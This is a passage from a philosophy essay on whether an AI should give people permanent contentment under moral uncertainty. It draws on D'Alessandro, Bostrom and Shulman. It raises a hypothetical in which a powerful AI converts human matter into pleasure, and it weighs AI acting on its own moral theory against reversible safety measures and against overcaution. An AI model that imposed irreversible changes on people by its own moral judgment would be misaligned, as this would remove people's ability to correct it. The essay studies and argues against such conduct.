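The calculation assumes that people will learn the answer, but philosophers have been arguing about pleasure since Epicurus. If people learn nothing, waiting only delays the decision. Misery also continues during the wait, and a hedonist can fairly object that miserable people go on suffering because other people have doubts. The best reply is that an AI can cure diseases and relieve poverty in the meantime without permanently setting anyone's mood.

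D'Alessandro gives similar reasons for preferring safe AI to AI that acts on a moral theory. He points out that safety measures can usually be undone, while the worst harms often can't. We also can't be surer that an AI is acting rightly than we are that four things are all true: its moral rules are correct, training gave it those rules, it applies them properly, and it approximates them well when it can't apply them directly. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each, and treats them as independent, is only about 66 percent sure of all four. If the woman in the example were only that sure about contentment, arranging it would be worth about 98, slightly less than leaving things as they are.

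He also cites Bostrom's discussion of a world in which maximizing pleasure is right and a powerful AI could turn all human matter into whatever feels the most pleasure. Bostrom would still set aside a small corner of the universe for human flourishing, though this would slightly reduce total value. In later work, Bostrom and Carl Shulman give protection against moral error as one reason for humans to go on existing. The equivalent for permanent contentment would be to make sure that some people remain untreated, so that they could go on asking whether the others were missing anything.

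Caution can go too far. D'Alessandro describes an argument that people with strict duties not to cause harm should do as little as possible, because almost anything they do affects who will be born and what those people will suffer. An AI that avoided every act of uncertain value would be just as useless. A narrower, more workable rule is that an AI should not arrange, for people in general, a change that would also remove their wish to undo it. Even davidad, who is now much more confident about ethics, told Vals that AI systems should be given values only with some means of revising them.

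This rule leaves the woman in case E free to choose contentment and doesn't imply that she is wrong to want it. But it assumes that people are better off if they can still discover their mistakes. The contented people wouldn't care about that, but people today can want it for their own future. A hedonist who is certain of her view has no reason to accept the rule. The rule also wouldn't stop a population from drifting into contentment one free choice at a time, and it wouldn't help the woman in case C, whose problem is that nobody has arranged anything for her.
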